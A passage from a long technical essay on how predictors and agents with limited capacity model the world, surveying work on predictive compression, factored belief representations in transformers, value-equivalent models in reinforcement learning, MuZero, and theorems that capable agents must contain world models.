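The best memory then maximises

I(M; future) − λ I(past; M),

where λ is the price of a bit of memory, measured in bits of prediction. At a price of 1 or more it is best to store nothing, because one bit of memory can never supply more than one bit of prediction. At lower prices, the solution assigns a history to a memory state m with probability proportional to P(m) exp(−D/λ), where D is the divergence between that history's forecast and the forecast from m. Histories with similar futures tend to share a state, and the forecast from that state is the average of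 theirs.

As the penalty on memory falls towards zero, the exponential term shrinks sharply for even small divergences, and each history is assigned with certainty to the state whose forecast is closest to its own. Histories then share a state only if they have the same distribution over futures, so the method recovers the causal states. Still and colleagues point out that the penalty must stay above zero, because at zero every memory that predicts perfectly scores the same, including one that stores the entire past. Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem needs a penalty on storage for the same reason.

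Still and Crutchfield (2007), in *Structure or Noise?*, traced the full trade-off between memory and predictive accuracy for a source with two hidden states, A and B. The source emits a 0 when it moves from B to A and a 1 at every other step. A 0 therefore shows that the source is in A, and the ideal predictor counts the 1s that follow. This gives infinitely many causal states, one for each count. If the source is equally likely to stay or switch at each step, the chance that the next symbol is 0 after n ones is n/(2n + 2). The values are 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.38, 0.40 and so on, approaching 0.5, so the forecasts after the first are much closer together.

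Using histories of five symbols, which reduce the causal states to six, they found that much smaller memories lose little:

| Memory states | Memory used (bits) | Predictive information lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

In the three-state memory, two states match the two most distinctive forecasts and the third covers all the others. This memory is a coarse version of the ideal one because it merges histories with similar futures. It also illustrates the marginal-value rule. The first 0.81 bits recover 91 percent of the predictive information, the next 0.62 bits recover 7 percent, and the next 0.49 bits recover 1.5 percent.

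Some sources compress less well. Still and colleagues also tried a source that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. With histories of three symbols, it has eight causal states. The best four-state model merges these in pairs and keeps half of the predictive information with a third of the full memory. Keeping 90 percent of the information takes about 70 percent of the memory.

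Their simplest example is the repeating sequence 0011. Depending on the position in the cycle, the next two symbols are 00, 01, 11 or 10, so predicting them perfectly takes 2 bits. The two-state memory they report merges 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. It stores whether the next two symbols are equal, which doesn't help predict the next symbol alone. Merging 00 with 01 and 11 with 10 also keeps 1 bit, but this bit always gives the next symbol. The two memories tie because the divergence was taken over both symbols together, which counts every bit about the pair equally. The second memory would score much better if the divergence were taken over the next symbol alone.

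But a predictor with one bit of memory could not keep that second bit up to date. Suppose it has stored "next is 0" and then sees a 0. The next symbol is 0 if this was the first 0 of the pair and 1 if it was the second, but the stored bit doesn't distinguish these cases. The bit for "equal or unequal" is easy to maintain because it flips at every step. The theory assumes that the predictor can compress its complete history when choosing what to store. A running system has only its old memory and the latest symbol, so the best memory for it may be different.

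### How close the small memory is to the ideal one

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, proved that compressing the past is equivalent to compressing the causal states, which are the ideal memory, if error depends only on how far the memory's forecast is from the true forecast. We can therefore build the best small memory by removing information from the ideal one, and keeping details that the ideal memory discards never helps.

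Without the condition on the loss, the best memory may have to keep information that has no bearing on the real future. Suppose the loss compares the output of a fixed, flawed forecasting program when it runs on the true past with its output when it runs on a reconstruction. The best memory then has to keep whatever that program uses, relevant or not. Similarly, if a network's later layers handle information badly, its earlier layers might have to keep whatever those later layers use.

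The theorem also helps with calculation. A method that starts from raw histories must cut them short, and Marzen and Crutchfield show how much predictive information this can lose. One source that Still and colleagues studied emits 1s only in blocks of even length. They looked three symbols back and two ahead, which captures less than a third of what is predictable about the source. Even when Marzen and Crutchfield started from the causal states and ran the optimisation from 500 random starting points for each trade-off between memory and prediction, they could not rule out having missed the best memory. Training a network by gradient descent is a much larger search of this kind, usually from one starting point.

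For most sources, ideal prediction requires infinite memory, so a predictor with limited memory must lose some information. In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) asked how fast memory must grow as the permitted error shrinks. They considered sources with a finite number of hidden states, where the ideal predictor can store a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points that occur often form a fractal.

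Their construction lays a grid of small boxes with side ε over the space of beliefs and stores only which box the current belief is in. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, so the predictive information lost, d, shrinks at least in proportion to ε. The number of occupied boxes grows as (1/ε) to the power of the fractal's dimension. For small errors, the number of memory states N therefore satisfies

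N ≲ (1/d)^dim.

One of their examples has a dimension of about 1.9, so cutting its error tenfold takes up to 79 times as many states, but that is at most 6.3 more bits. For the source that counts 1s, which has a separate causal state for each count, they expect the error to fall exponentially with the number of states. This fits Still and Crutchfield's table, where each extra state after the second cuts the loss by a factor of four or more.

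These upper bounds come from one way of compressing beliefs, so the best memory may be smaller and need not look like a grid. They show that a predictor can work with an approximate belief state. Storing the last few symbols exactly, the more familiar approach, can take far more states to reach the same error if the source has long-lasting correlations.

A shortage of data can also justify a small model. In a sample of only 100 symbols, some apparent differences between histories are due to chance, and a memory with a separate state for each would fit noise. Still and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this effect and recovered the correct number of states, two, for a source that never emits two 0s in a row. So a network that stores fewer distinctions than the ideal predictor has not necessarily run out of memory.

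### A world made of parts

Dimensions are a more natural unit than bits for a network's width. One activation is a real number and can in principle hold many bits, but a later layer can easily read two unrelated quantities only if they lie along different directions. The number of dimensions needed to represent a belief is therefore a separate question from the number of bits, and it becomes important when the world has many parts.

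N parts with three hidden states each have 3^N possible combinations of states. A joint belief gives a probability to every combination, and since the probabilities must add up to one, it varies in 3^N − 1 dimensions. A factored belief keeps a separate distribution for each part, which takes only 2N dimensions. With 20 parts, the joint belief takes about 3.5 billion dimensions, while the factored belief takes 40.

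Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, worked out when the cheap form is as good as the expensive one. Factoring loses only the dependence between parts. The closest factored belief, measured by divergence, is the product of the separate distributions, and the divergence that remains is the total correlation among the parts. If the parts start out independent and every observation updates the belief about each part separately, the total correlation stays at zero and factoring loses nothing. In symbols, the update table for each token must be a product of one table per part:

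T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T_N⁽ˣ⁾.

The parts can still influence one another through what they emit, as long as the observer sees what was emitted.

Noise breaks this condition. Suppose two switches are each on or off with equal probability, and a message reports both positions. Half the time the message is correct, and the other half it is one of the four possible reports, chosen at random. If the message reads "on, on", the probability that both switches are on is 62.5 percent, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 12.5 percent. Taken separately, each switch is on with probability 75 percent.

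Suppose someone then checks the second switch and finds it off. The message must have been noise, so the probability that the first switch is on returns to 50 percent. A factored belief cannot make this correction and leaves the probability at 75 percent. The message supplied 0.45 bits of information about the switches, and the factored belief keeps 0.38 bits.

### Networks that factor without being forced to

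Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a world with five parts, or factors. Three of the factors each had three hidden states and emitted one of three symbols. The other two each emitted one of four symbols and came from a process that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce. Beliefs about any one factor vary in two dimensions. The five symbols at each step formed a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432 possibilities. The network received only the token's number, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five separate symbols. A joint belief about all five factors varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in a total of 5 × 2 = 10.

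The main network had four layers and a width of 120, so it had ample room for the factored form but not for the complete joint one. It trained on next-token prediction, with sequences of eight tokens and no penalty on large weights. The experiment had three versions:

- In the independent version, the five factors ran side by side without influencing one another.
- In the chain version, what earlier factors emitted affected how later ones behaved, but in a way that still allowed lossless factoring.
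- In the indecomposable version, a random token replaced the true one with probability ε, at settings from 0 to 0.5. As with the switches, this links the beliefs about different factors, and factoring loses information.

In the independent version, linear regression recovered the belief about each factor from the network's activations. Covering 95 percent of the variance in those activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after, whereas the joint form would need 135. The factors also occupied nearly separate directions. Their individual dimensions added up to 14, and together they spanned 12. This separation was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. The chain version gave the same result, with about 10 dimensions.

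When Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with a width of 480, nearly twice what the joint form needs, the network still used the factored form, which suggests that limited room was not the only reason for it. Recurrent networks, which update a running memory token by token, gave similar but less clear results. One with a width of 32 needed about 10 dimensions, and one with a width of 64 needed about 16. Even at a width of 256, which has enough room for all 242 dimensions of the joint form, the spread of variance was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

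In the independent version, the factored and joint forms predict equally well, so this control shows only that training finds the smaller one. The noisy version is the harder test because the factored form predicts worse there. At every noise level ε, the transformers collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When ε was 0.05 or lower, they ended up with only slightly more dimensions than expected for the factored form. When ε was 0.1 or higher, they slowly spread into more dimensions and their predictions improved. Even at the highest noise level, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored form than the joint one.

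The early collapse comes from a bias in learning, not a lack of width. A network with 120 dimensions was using only 10, which made it less accurate, and it later used more. The shortfall at the end of training is harder to explain, since the main network was too narrow for the full joint belief and might also have used more dimensions with further training. The 95 percent threshold may also exclude directions that have little variance but carry useful information about how the factors are related.

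These results are evidence against inferring a network's capacity from its simplifications. Someone who found a factored belief in a trained network might conclude that the joint one did not fit, but for the wide networks that would be wrong. The results also weaken the premise that training comes near the best solution that fits, at least early in training, because the networks spent time at a worse solution than one they later reached. They are more consistent with the premise about resemblance, because a factored belief is a recognisable part of the ideal one, with every factor intact and only the links between them missing.

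Shai and colleagues expect large models to use factored representations too, because no network of practical width could encode a joint belief over everything a text might mention. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from small networks and a world built from five cleanly separated parts.

### Beliefs that attention can compute

The factored networks could use more than one form, but a transformer layer cannot carry out the ideal procedure, Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens with weights that cannot be negative.

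Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what belief a single layer of attention can form under this restriction. If S is the current hidden state and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens so far, it is

P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)].

The sum starts from the belief before any tokens and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only evidence. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be A or B and never changes, and each token matches it 80 percent of the time. After two tokens that indicate A, the correct probability of A is 94 percent, but the sum gives 50 + 30 + 30 = 110 percent, which is not a valid probability.

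In this example, though, the sum still contains enough information to recover the correct answer. Both depend only on how many more tokens indicate A than B, so a later step could turn 110 percent into 94. Piotrowski and colleagues found these two steps in one-layer transformers trained on a source with three hidden states. After attention, the activations closely matched the sum of corrections over a middle range of settings, but matched it less well when the tokens were much more or much less informative. The next part of the layer, a small network that processes each position separately, then stretched and compressed this pattern into something close to the true belief states.

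The theory also predicts how fast old tokens lose influence. If the source moves to each of its other two states with probability x, a token n steps back should have a weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. At x = 0.15, each step back multiplies the weight by 0.55, and the trained attention weights followed this curve.

If x is more than one third, the source tends to leave its current state, and 1 − 3x is negative. A token one step back is then evidence against the state it indicates, a token two steps back is evidence for it, and the sign keeps alternating with distance. One attention head cannot produce this pattern, because its weights are never negative. Piotrowski and colleagues found that a network with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. A network with two heads recovered the predicted pattern by using one head for the positive contributions and the other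 for the negative ones. Extra width would not obviously have made up for the missing head, because its absence limited what the network could compute.

The ideal belief state cannot be found in the middle of such a layer, even when the network goes on to compute it almost exactly. A network's intermediate representations depend on the operations available to it as well as on its prediction task.

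All of these networks learned from artificial sources with known hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar structure in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson then grouped related directions and looked for groups whose activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs over a few hidden states would.

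Thirteen groups looked promising. In five of them, the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single direction did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. A second test pushed the activations towards a chosen corner of the shape to see whether the text changed accordingly. It was less convincing, because the random groups scored about as well as most of the real ones. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Stronger evidence is hard to get because nobody has a list of the true hidden states behind ordinary text to compare the shapes with.

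## Modelling only what changes decisions

With 2 bits a day, the gardener's logger stored nothing about the cellar. If the seed potatoes there make squared errors matter 16 times as much as elsewhere, the cellar's effective variance is 16, the same as outdoors, so each gets 1 bit. That reduces the weighted error of each from 16 to 4, which equals the greenhouse's variance, so the greenhouse gets no bits.

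| Weight on cellar errors | Outdoors | Greenhouse | Cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 16 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The second log records the temperatures less accurately, with a total squared error of 8.25 compared with 5 for the first, but its weighted cost is lower, at 12 compared with 20. To work out which temperatures an optimal 2-bit log records, someone would also need to know the weights.

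The weights on an agent's errors have to come from its decisions, because an error matters only if it leads the agent to a worse action. For linear systems, Tanaka and colleagues could calculate these weights from the control objective. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a more general criterion.

### Value equivalence

A model in reinforcement learning has two parts. The first is the expected reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the second is the probability p(s′|s, a) that the next state is s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function v gives each state a number, usually an estimate of the total future reward from there, with rewards one step later counting only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. Planning algorithms improve such estimates with the Bellman update:

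T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

This is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies Π and a chosen set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

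where T uses one model and T̃ the other. The two models may disagree about anything that doesn't affect these updates.

Their smallest example has three states. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1, and states 2 and 3 always lead straight back to state 1. In state 1 it chooses between actions a and b. The model is too small to store three separate probabilities for each action. It has one adjustable number, the probability of moving to state 2, and must divide the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

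| From state 1 | Action a: to 1, 2, 3 | Action b: to 1, 2, 3 | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |
| Maximum-likelihood model | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | b |
| Value-equivalence model | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | a |

Maximum likelihood, the usual method, picks the model that makes the observed transitions most probable. That model gets the probability of state 2 exactly right and so halves the probability of staying in state 1, the only probability that affects reward. An agent planning with this model chooses action b and earns a reward on 62.5 percent of steps in the long run, while action a would earn one on 71 percent.

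The value-equivalence model is only approximate, because its one number cannot reach the true 0.6. It is a terrible forecast, since it rules out a move to state 2 that happens 40 percent of the time, which makes its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth infinite. But states 2 and 3 are worth the same, so confusing them does not affect its value estimates. The model is a useful coarse version of the ideal one because the states it confuses are alike in a way that matters to the task. Someone who tested it on its forecasts would conclude that it had learned almost nothing about action a.

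### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Adding a policy or a function can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models, because each one adds equations that a model must satisfy. Four Rooms, one of Grimm and colleagues' test environments, is a small maze with 68 states and four actions, so it has 272 state-action pairs. The next-state probabilities for each pair must add up to one, so a model has 67 free numbers per pair, or 18,224 in all.

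Requiring correct updates for one function fixes one weighted average of the probabilities for each state-action pair, which removes up to 272 free numbers. A function that is a combination of earlier ones removes none. After 67 suitable functions, only the true model remains. Four policies are enough here, one for each action, because the update for any other policy is an average of these four policies' updates. With a single policy, each function would remove at most 68 free numbers. The general bound on how many free numbers remain is |S|(|S||A| − mk), for |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions.

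A system too small to hold the true model therefore cannot be value equivalent for every policy and function, but it may be for the ones that planning uses. In the three-state example, states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy, and Bellman updates preserve this equality. A model that is correct for functions that assign these two states equal values gives the same plans as the true environment, and it needs only one correct number per action, the probability of staying in state 1.

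Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on Four Rooms and on Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle intercepts a falling ball. They limited capacity by forcing each prediction through fewer intermediate categories than there were states. Both kinds of model learned from a million random moves. They then planned with each model and measured the resulting policy in the real environment over 30 runs. The value-equivalence models gave better policies in every setting, and their advantage was largest when capacity was lowest.

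That comparison slightly favoured value equivalence. The functions in V were the true values of randomly chosen policies, which the experimenters calculated from the real environment, and this gave it information the other learner lacked. In a second set of experiments, the functions came from the agent's own way of representing values, and value equivalence still performed much better. One of these experiments used neural networks for both the model and the value function in Cart-pole, a pole-balancing task.

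*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a related idea to a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper. The method weights errors in each direction of the state by how steeply the value function changes in that direction, much like the weight on the cellar. When the experimenters added irrelevant dimensions to the state, a maximum-likelihood model used more of its capacity on them and performance fell. The value-weighted model was less affected, but with 20 irrelevant dimensions neither model could consistently keep the robot stable. Value weighting saves capacity only if the agent already has a fair estimate of the values, and here the agent had too little data for its value function to separate the relevant dimensions from the others.

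Ordinary prediction wastes capacity in larger systems too. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied robot controllers that predict images of the future and then work out which actions would produce them. Actions inferred from real recordings of unfamiliar tasks succeeded almost as often as replayed demonstrations, but actions inferred from predicted images mostly failed. The errors were concentrated around the gripper and its points of contact, while the models used capacity on the background.

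### Choosing what to learn

Grimm and colleagues take the sets of policies and functions as given and look for a model that fits. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, ask what an agent should try to learn if even a value-equivalent model is too much for it to learn. Their agent starts uncertain about which environment it is in and chooses a lossy compression of that environment to learn.

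The distortion between an environment M and a simplified one M̂ is the largest squared difference between their Bellman updates:

d(M, M̂) = max (T_π v(s) − T̂_π v(s))²,

taken over all states s and over the chosen policies and functions. The rate-distortion function then gives the least information about the true environment that the target must contain if its average distortion is to stay below a set level. When that level is zero, the target is exactly value equivalent.

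Learning proceeds in episodes. In each one, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It computes the best compression for its current beliefs, which is a rule that turns any candidate environment into a simplified one, possibly with some randomness.
2. It draws a candidate at random from its beliefs about the true environment.
3. It applies the rule to the candidate.
4. It follows the policy that would be optimal in the simplified environment.
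5. It updates its beliefs with what happened.

Without the first and third steps, this is an older method, posterior sampling, which keeps exploring until it has identified the whole environment.

Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the difference with an agent whose every action takes effect in N environments at once, where the reward in the n-th is at most 1/n. Posterior sampling tries to learn all N. The new method can concentrate on the first few, and they argue that the others contribute a negligible amount. That doesn't follow from the 1/n limit. If N is a million, rewards in the first thousand environments can add up to 7.5 per step, and rewards in the rest can add up to 6.9. If the limit were 1/n², the rest could add only 0.001, and ignoring them would be safe. An agent can drop fine details only if their combined effect is small, and they can have a large combined effect even when each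 one matters little.

Their main result bounds the agent's total regret over K episodes of H steps each. If the agent can acquire and retain an amount of information R, then

regret ≤ √(ΓKR) + 2KH√D(R).

D(R) is the smallest average distortion possible with R, and Γ is an upper bound on the agent's squared regret per unit of information gained. The first term is the regret from learning the target, and the second is the regret from targeting a simplified environment. As K grows, only the first term's average per episode shrinks.

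To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, let H be 10 and Γ be 100. Suppose a simple target needs 25 units of information and has a distortion of 0.0004, while a detailed target needs 100 units and has a distortion of 0.0001.

| Bound on regret per episode | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|
| after 10,000 episodes | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| after 1,000,000 episodes | 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

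An agent with a short life gets a better guarantee from the simple target, even if it has room for the detailed one.

The bound assumes that a finite Γ exists, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to later work. The distortion is also demanding because it must cover every deterministic policy and all the corresponding value functions. They prove a similar bound for a looser distortion that compares only the values of actions under optimal play. When the number of states is finite and the agent learns the target exactly, the bound grows with the square root of the number of states instead of linearly.

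R limits the information an agent acquires, not the size of its network. A huge network that has seen ten episodes has a small R, and the bound doesn't determine whether a given target would fit into a given number of weights or how long planning with it would take. The algorithm itself keeps its whole history and a full set of beliefs about the true environment, so it could not run in a memory that held only R. R also differs from live information per step. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts R with theories of human and animal choice that limit I(S;A), the information that the current state can pass to the current action.

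### MuZero away from its own policy

The best-known system with a model of this kind is MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It converts an observation into a hidden state and learns to predict how that state changes with each action. It is trained to predict rewards, values and the policy that its own search produces, but not the next observation. *Proper Value Equivalence*, a follow-up by Grimm and colleagues, connects a simplified version of this training loss to value equivalence.

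In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model is value equivalent. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps under MuZero's own policy, but they grew steadily with the length of the sequence.

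The errors also grew as sequences became less likely under that policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training gave poor estimates for the policies that the same agent adopted later. This limits planning, because an agent cannot find a better policy by searching a model that undervalues that policy.

MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy network rates highly. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and let the search treat all actions alike, planning with the learned model still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than planning with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. Guided searches in Cart Pole stayed on sequences where the model's errors were smaller, so the policy network keeps the search within the region where the model is accurate.

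MuZero's world model is partial in a fairly strict sense, because it is accurate for the actions MuZero tends to take and unreliable for others. This difference comes mostly from the training data. He et al. did not vary the size of the network, so their results are not evidence that it ran out of capacity.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go, the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for many moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games, errors built up quickly after five steps, the length of the predictions in training. The decoder also did worse on positions from early training, which the finished agent rarely reaches.

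In Breakout the decoder often failed to show the ball, the one object the player has to hit. The decoder is trained to reduce error over the whole picture, and the ball takes up so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to that error. The agent with the decoder still scored 359 points, against 383 for one without, which it could hardly have done without information about where the ball was.

### Variables that training leaves out

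Experiments with known hidden variables can check more directly what a network has stored. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, separates two questions about a variable. Reachability is whether the training signals contain enough information to identify it. Admission is whether a simple regression can then recover it from the network's internal state. (The third question, assignment, concerns which source of information the network uses.)

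In one experiment, Vakalis trained a world model to reconstruct images and predict values. Four slowly changing quantities affected each image, along with a distractor that varied far more. When the value target was a single combination of the four quantities, regression on the network's state explained only about 10 percent of the four quantities' variance. With targets for all four, it explained 76.5 percent. As Vakalis increased the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of recoverable quantities rose in step, from one to four. Giving a single target more weight did not make a second quantity recoverable.

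We would expect this from Grimm and colleagues' equations, in which each independent function adds a new constraint on the model. Value targets matter less when prediction is already enough to make the network store the relevant quantities. In another environment, where all four quantities were plainly visible in every frame, the network learned to store them from reconstruction alone, and adding a value target gave no further benefit.

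A second experiment concerned a coefficient that controls how strongly one observation depends on the one before. It stays fixed within an episode, and no single frame reveals it. A regression on products of successive frames explained 81 percent of its variance, so the frames did contain information about it. But in five networks trained only to predict the next token, Vakalis could not recover the coefficient from any part of the internal state. Tracking it would have lowered the next-token loss by only 0.32 to 0.35 percent.

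Vakalis then added a small output module, called a head, that had to predict the coefficient. The architecture, data and number of training steps stayed the same. In one of two runs, regression on the network's state now explained 78 percent of the coefficient's variance. The other run memorised its training episodes, but it too learned to estimate the coefficient (73 percent of variance) once Vakalis gave the head's loss ten times the weight. Next-token loss hardly changed.

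The marginal-value rule doesn't explain the missing coefficient, because the network evidently had room for it, and a network with spare capacity should store anything that lowers its loss, however slightly. Training stopped before the network learned the coefficient. The result also complicates the premise that training comes near the best solution that fits within a network's capacity, since a network can be within half a percent of the best loss and still lack an entire variable. Vakalis describes this experiment as exploratory. It covers one artificial environment, and the failure of a regression to recover the coefficient doesn't prove that the network holds no trace of it.

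The experiment on assignment is another reason not to predict what a network represents from the loss alone. A variable was available both from single frames and from how the system responded over time. Vakalis changed the environment to reverse which source would raise the loss more if removed, and predicted in advance that the network would switch to that source. The network relied on single frames in both environments, although networks trained without that source learned the variable well enough from the responses.

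Even a variable that a network stores may have no effect on its decisions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, studied a navigation task in which a planner measures the distance between predicted states and a goal state in the network's activation space. Information about position accounted for only 0.5 to 0.7 percent of the squared distance, so it barely influenced the choice of action, and the planner succeeded 1.7 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues measured distance using only the directions that encode position, success rose to 90.8 percent with the same world model. The choice of distortion measure therefore matters when a system uses its model to choose actions, as well as when it compresses the world.

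### When the goal changes

Modelling only what matters now leaves out information that may matter later. If the gardener moves the potatoes from the cellar to the greenhouse, the log made for the cellar contains nothing about the greenhouse, and no later calculation can recover that information.

Trained world models have this problem. *AnyGoal* (2026) keeps the dynamics of familiar test environments but gives the agent a new goal, and current models do worse. In one task, Avoid-T, the agent only has to avoid a block using movements it has already learned, and the model fails. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, also find that the internal states of neural world models are usually tied to the training task. In their design, rewards depend only on a set of symbolic variables, which are separate from the part of the state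 that reconstructs observations. The model adapts to new rewards without further experience, as long as those rewards depend on the same symbols.

Value weighting is not the only cause of these failures. *AnyGoal* attributes some of them to training data from agents pursuing a goal, which rarely show what other actions would do. A model that predicts every pixel can fail for the same reason. Alver and Precup (2023), in *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning*, found that modelling only the relevant aspects of an environment can even make planning more robust when conditions change, since a change in something the model leaves out cannot affect its predictions.

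A more complete answer is to train for many goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which the values of actions for a rich enough set of goals uniquely determine the environment's dynamics. An agent with accurate values for all those goals would implicitly have a full world model. Four Rooms showed a similar effect, where 67 suitable functions ruled out every model except the true one. But an agent too small to represent the full dynamics cannot have accurate values for all the goals, so it has to favour some over others.

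A network that knows how likely each goal is can weight errors by their average importance. Suppose the gardener must design the log before learning whether cellar errors will count once or 16 times, and the two are equally likely. The average weight is 8.5, so the best split of 2 bits is about 1.15 for outdoors, 0.15 for the greenhouse and 0.70 for the cellar.

| Log designed for | Cost if the cellar counts once | Cost if it counts 16 times | Average cost |
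|---|---|---|---|
| a weight of 1 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| a weight of 16 | 8.25 | 12 | 10.1 |
| either, with equal chances | 6.9 | 12.6 | 9.7 |

The compromise log does best on average, although another log is always better once the gardener knows the weight. It also records something about all three places, as a log made for plain prediction would if it had a larger budget. The less an agent knows about its future goals, the more its best small model resembles a general-purpose one, and the less accurate that model is for any particular goal.

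## Theorems that guarantee an accurate model only in places

Several recent theorems show how accurate an agent's world model must be, given the agent's performance over a family of goals. Depending on the goals, the guarantee can cover the whole environment or only a few actions in a few states.

### Reading a probability off a bet

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see the state of their environment exactly. The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of every transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

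A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, meaning that its chance of success on each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

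The proof derives each probability from the agent's choice between two bets. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, returning to its starting position after each push, and the door opens 70 percent of the time. The robot's first move commits it to a goal. If it turns left, the door must open at most r times for it to succeed, and if it turns right, the door must open more than r times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its best option is to pick the more likely outcome.

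| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most r |

An optimal robot switches bets at r = 7, which implies that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, it switches at r = 70, which narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. A less reliable robot, with δ = 0.2, can take the wrong bet only at r = 69 or r = 70, where the two chances are close.

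Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each push adds two sub-goals, so 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. With δ = 0.2, the bound for the door is 0.05. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the depth grows. The theorem is about information in the agent's behaviour and does not show that the agent consults a model when it plans.

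Even this guarantee has gaps. Suppose a push sets off an alarm once in 200 times. The chance of no alarm in 100 pushes is 61 percent, so an optimal robot bets that there will be none, just as it would if the alarm never went off. It can therefore bet optimally on 100 pushes without knowing about the alarm. An agent whose goals all end with the next step can know even less, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent put no useful bounds on the probabilities.

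They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell with depth at about the predicted rate. At least in small environments, good average performance seems to be enough to recover a model that is accurate on average.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and found simpler bets that work for deterministic agents. For example, the robot could choose between betting that the door will open several times in a row and betting that it will stay shut once. The chance of three openings in a row is 34 percent, of four is 24 percent, and of the door staying shut once is 30 percent. An optimal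 robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure but not four, so the door's chance of opening on each try must be between 68 and 72 percent.

Cifuentes also covers agents that cannot see the state. Even if every state looks the same, an agent that does well on these bets must know the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without ever finding out that it did. If goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

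### Actions that do what the agent intends

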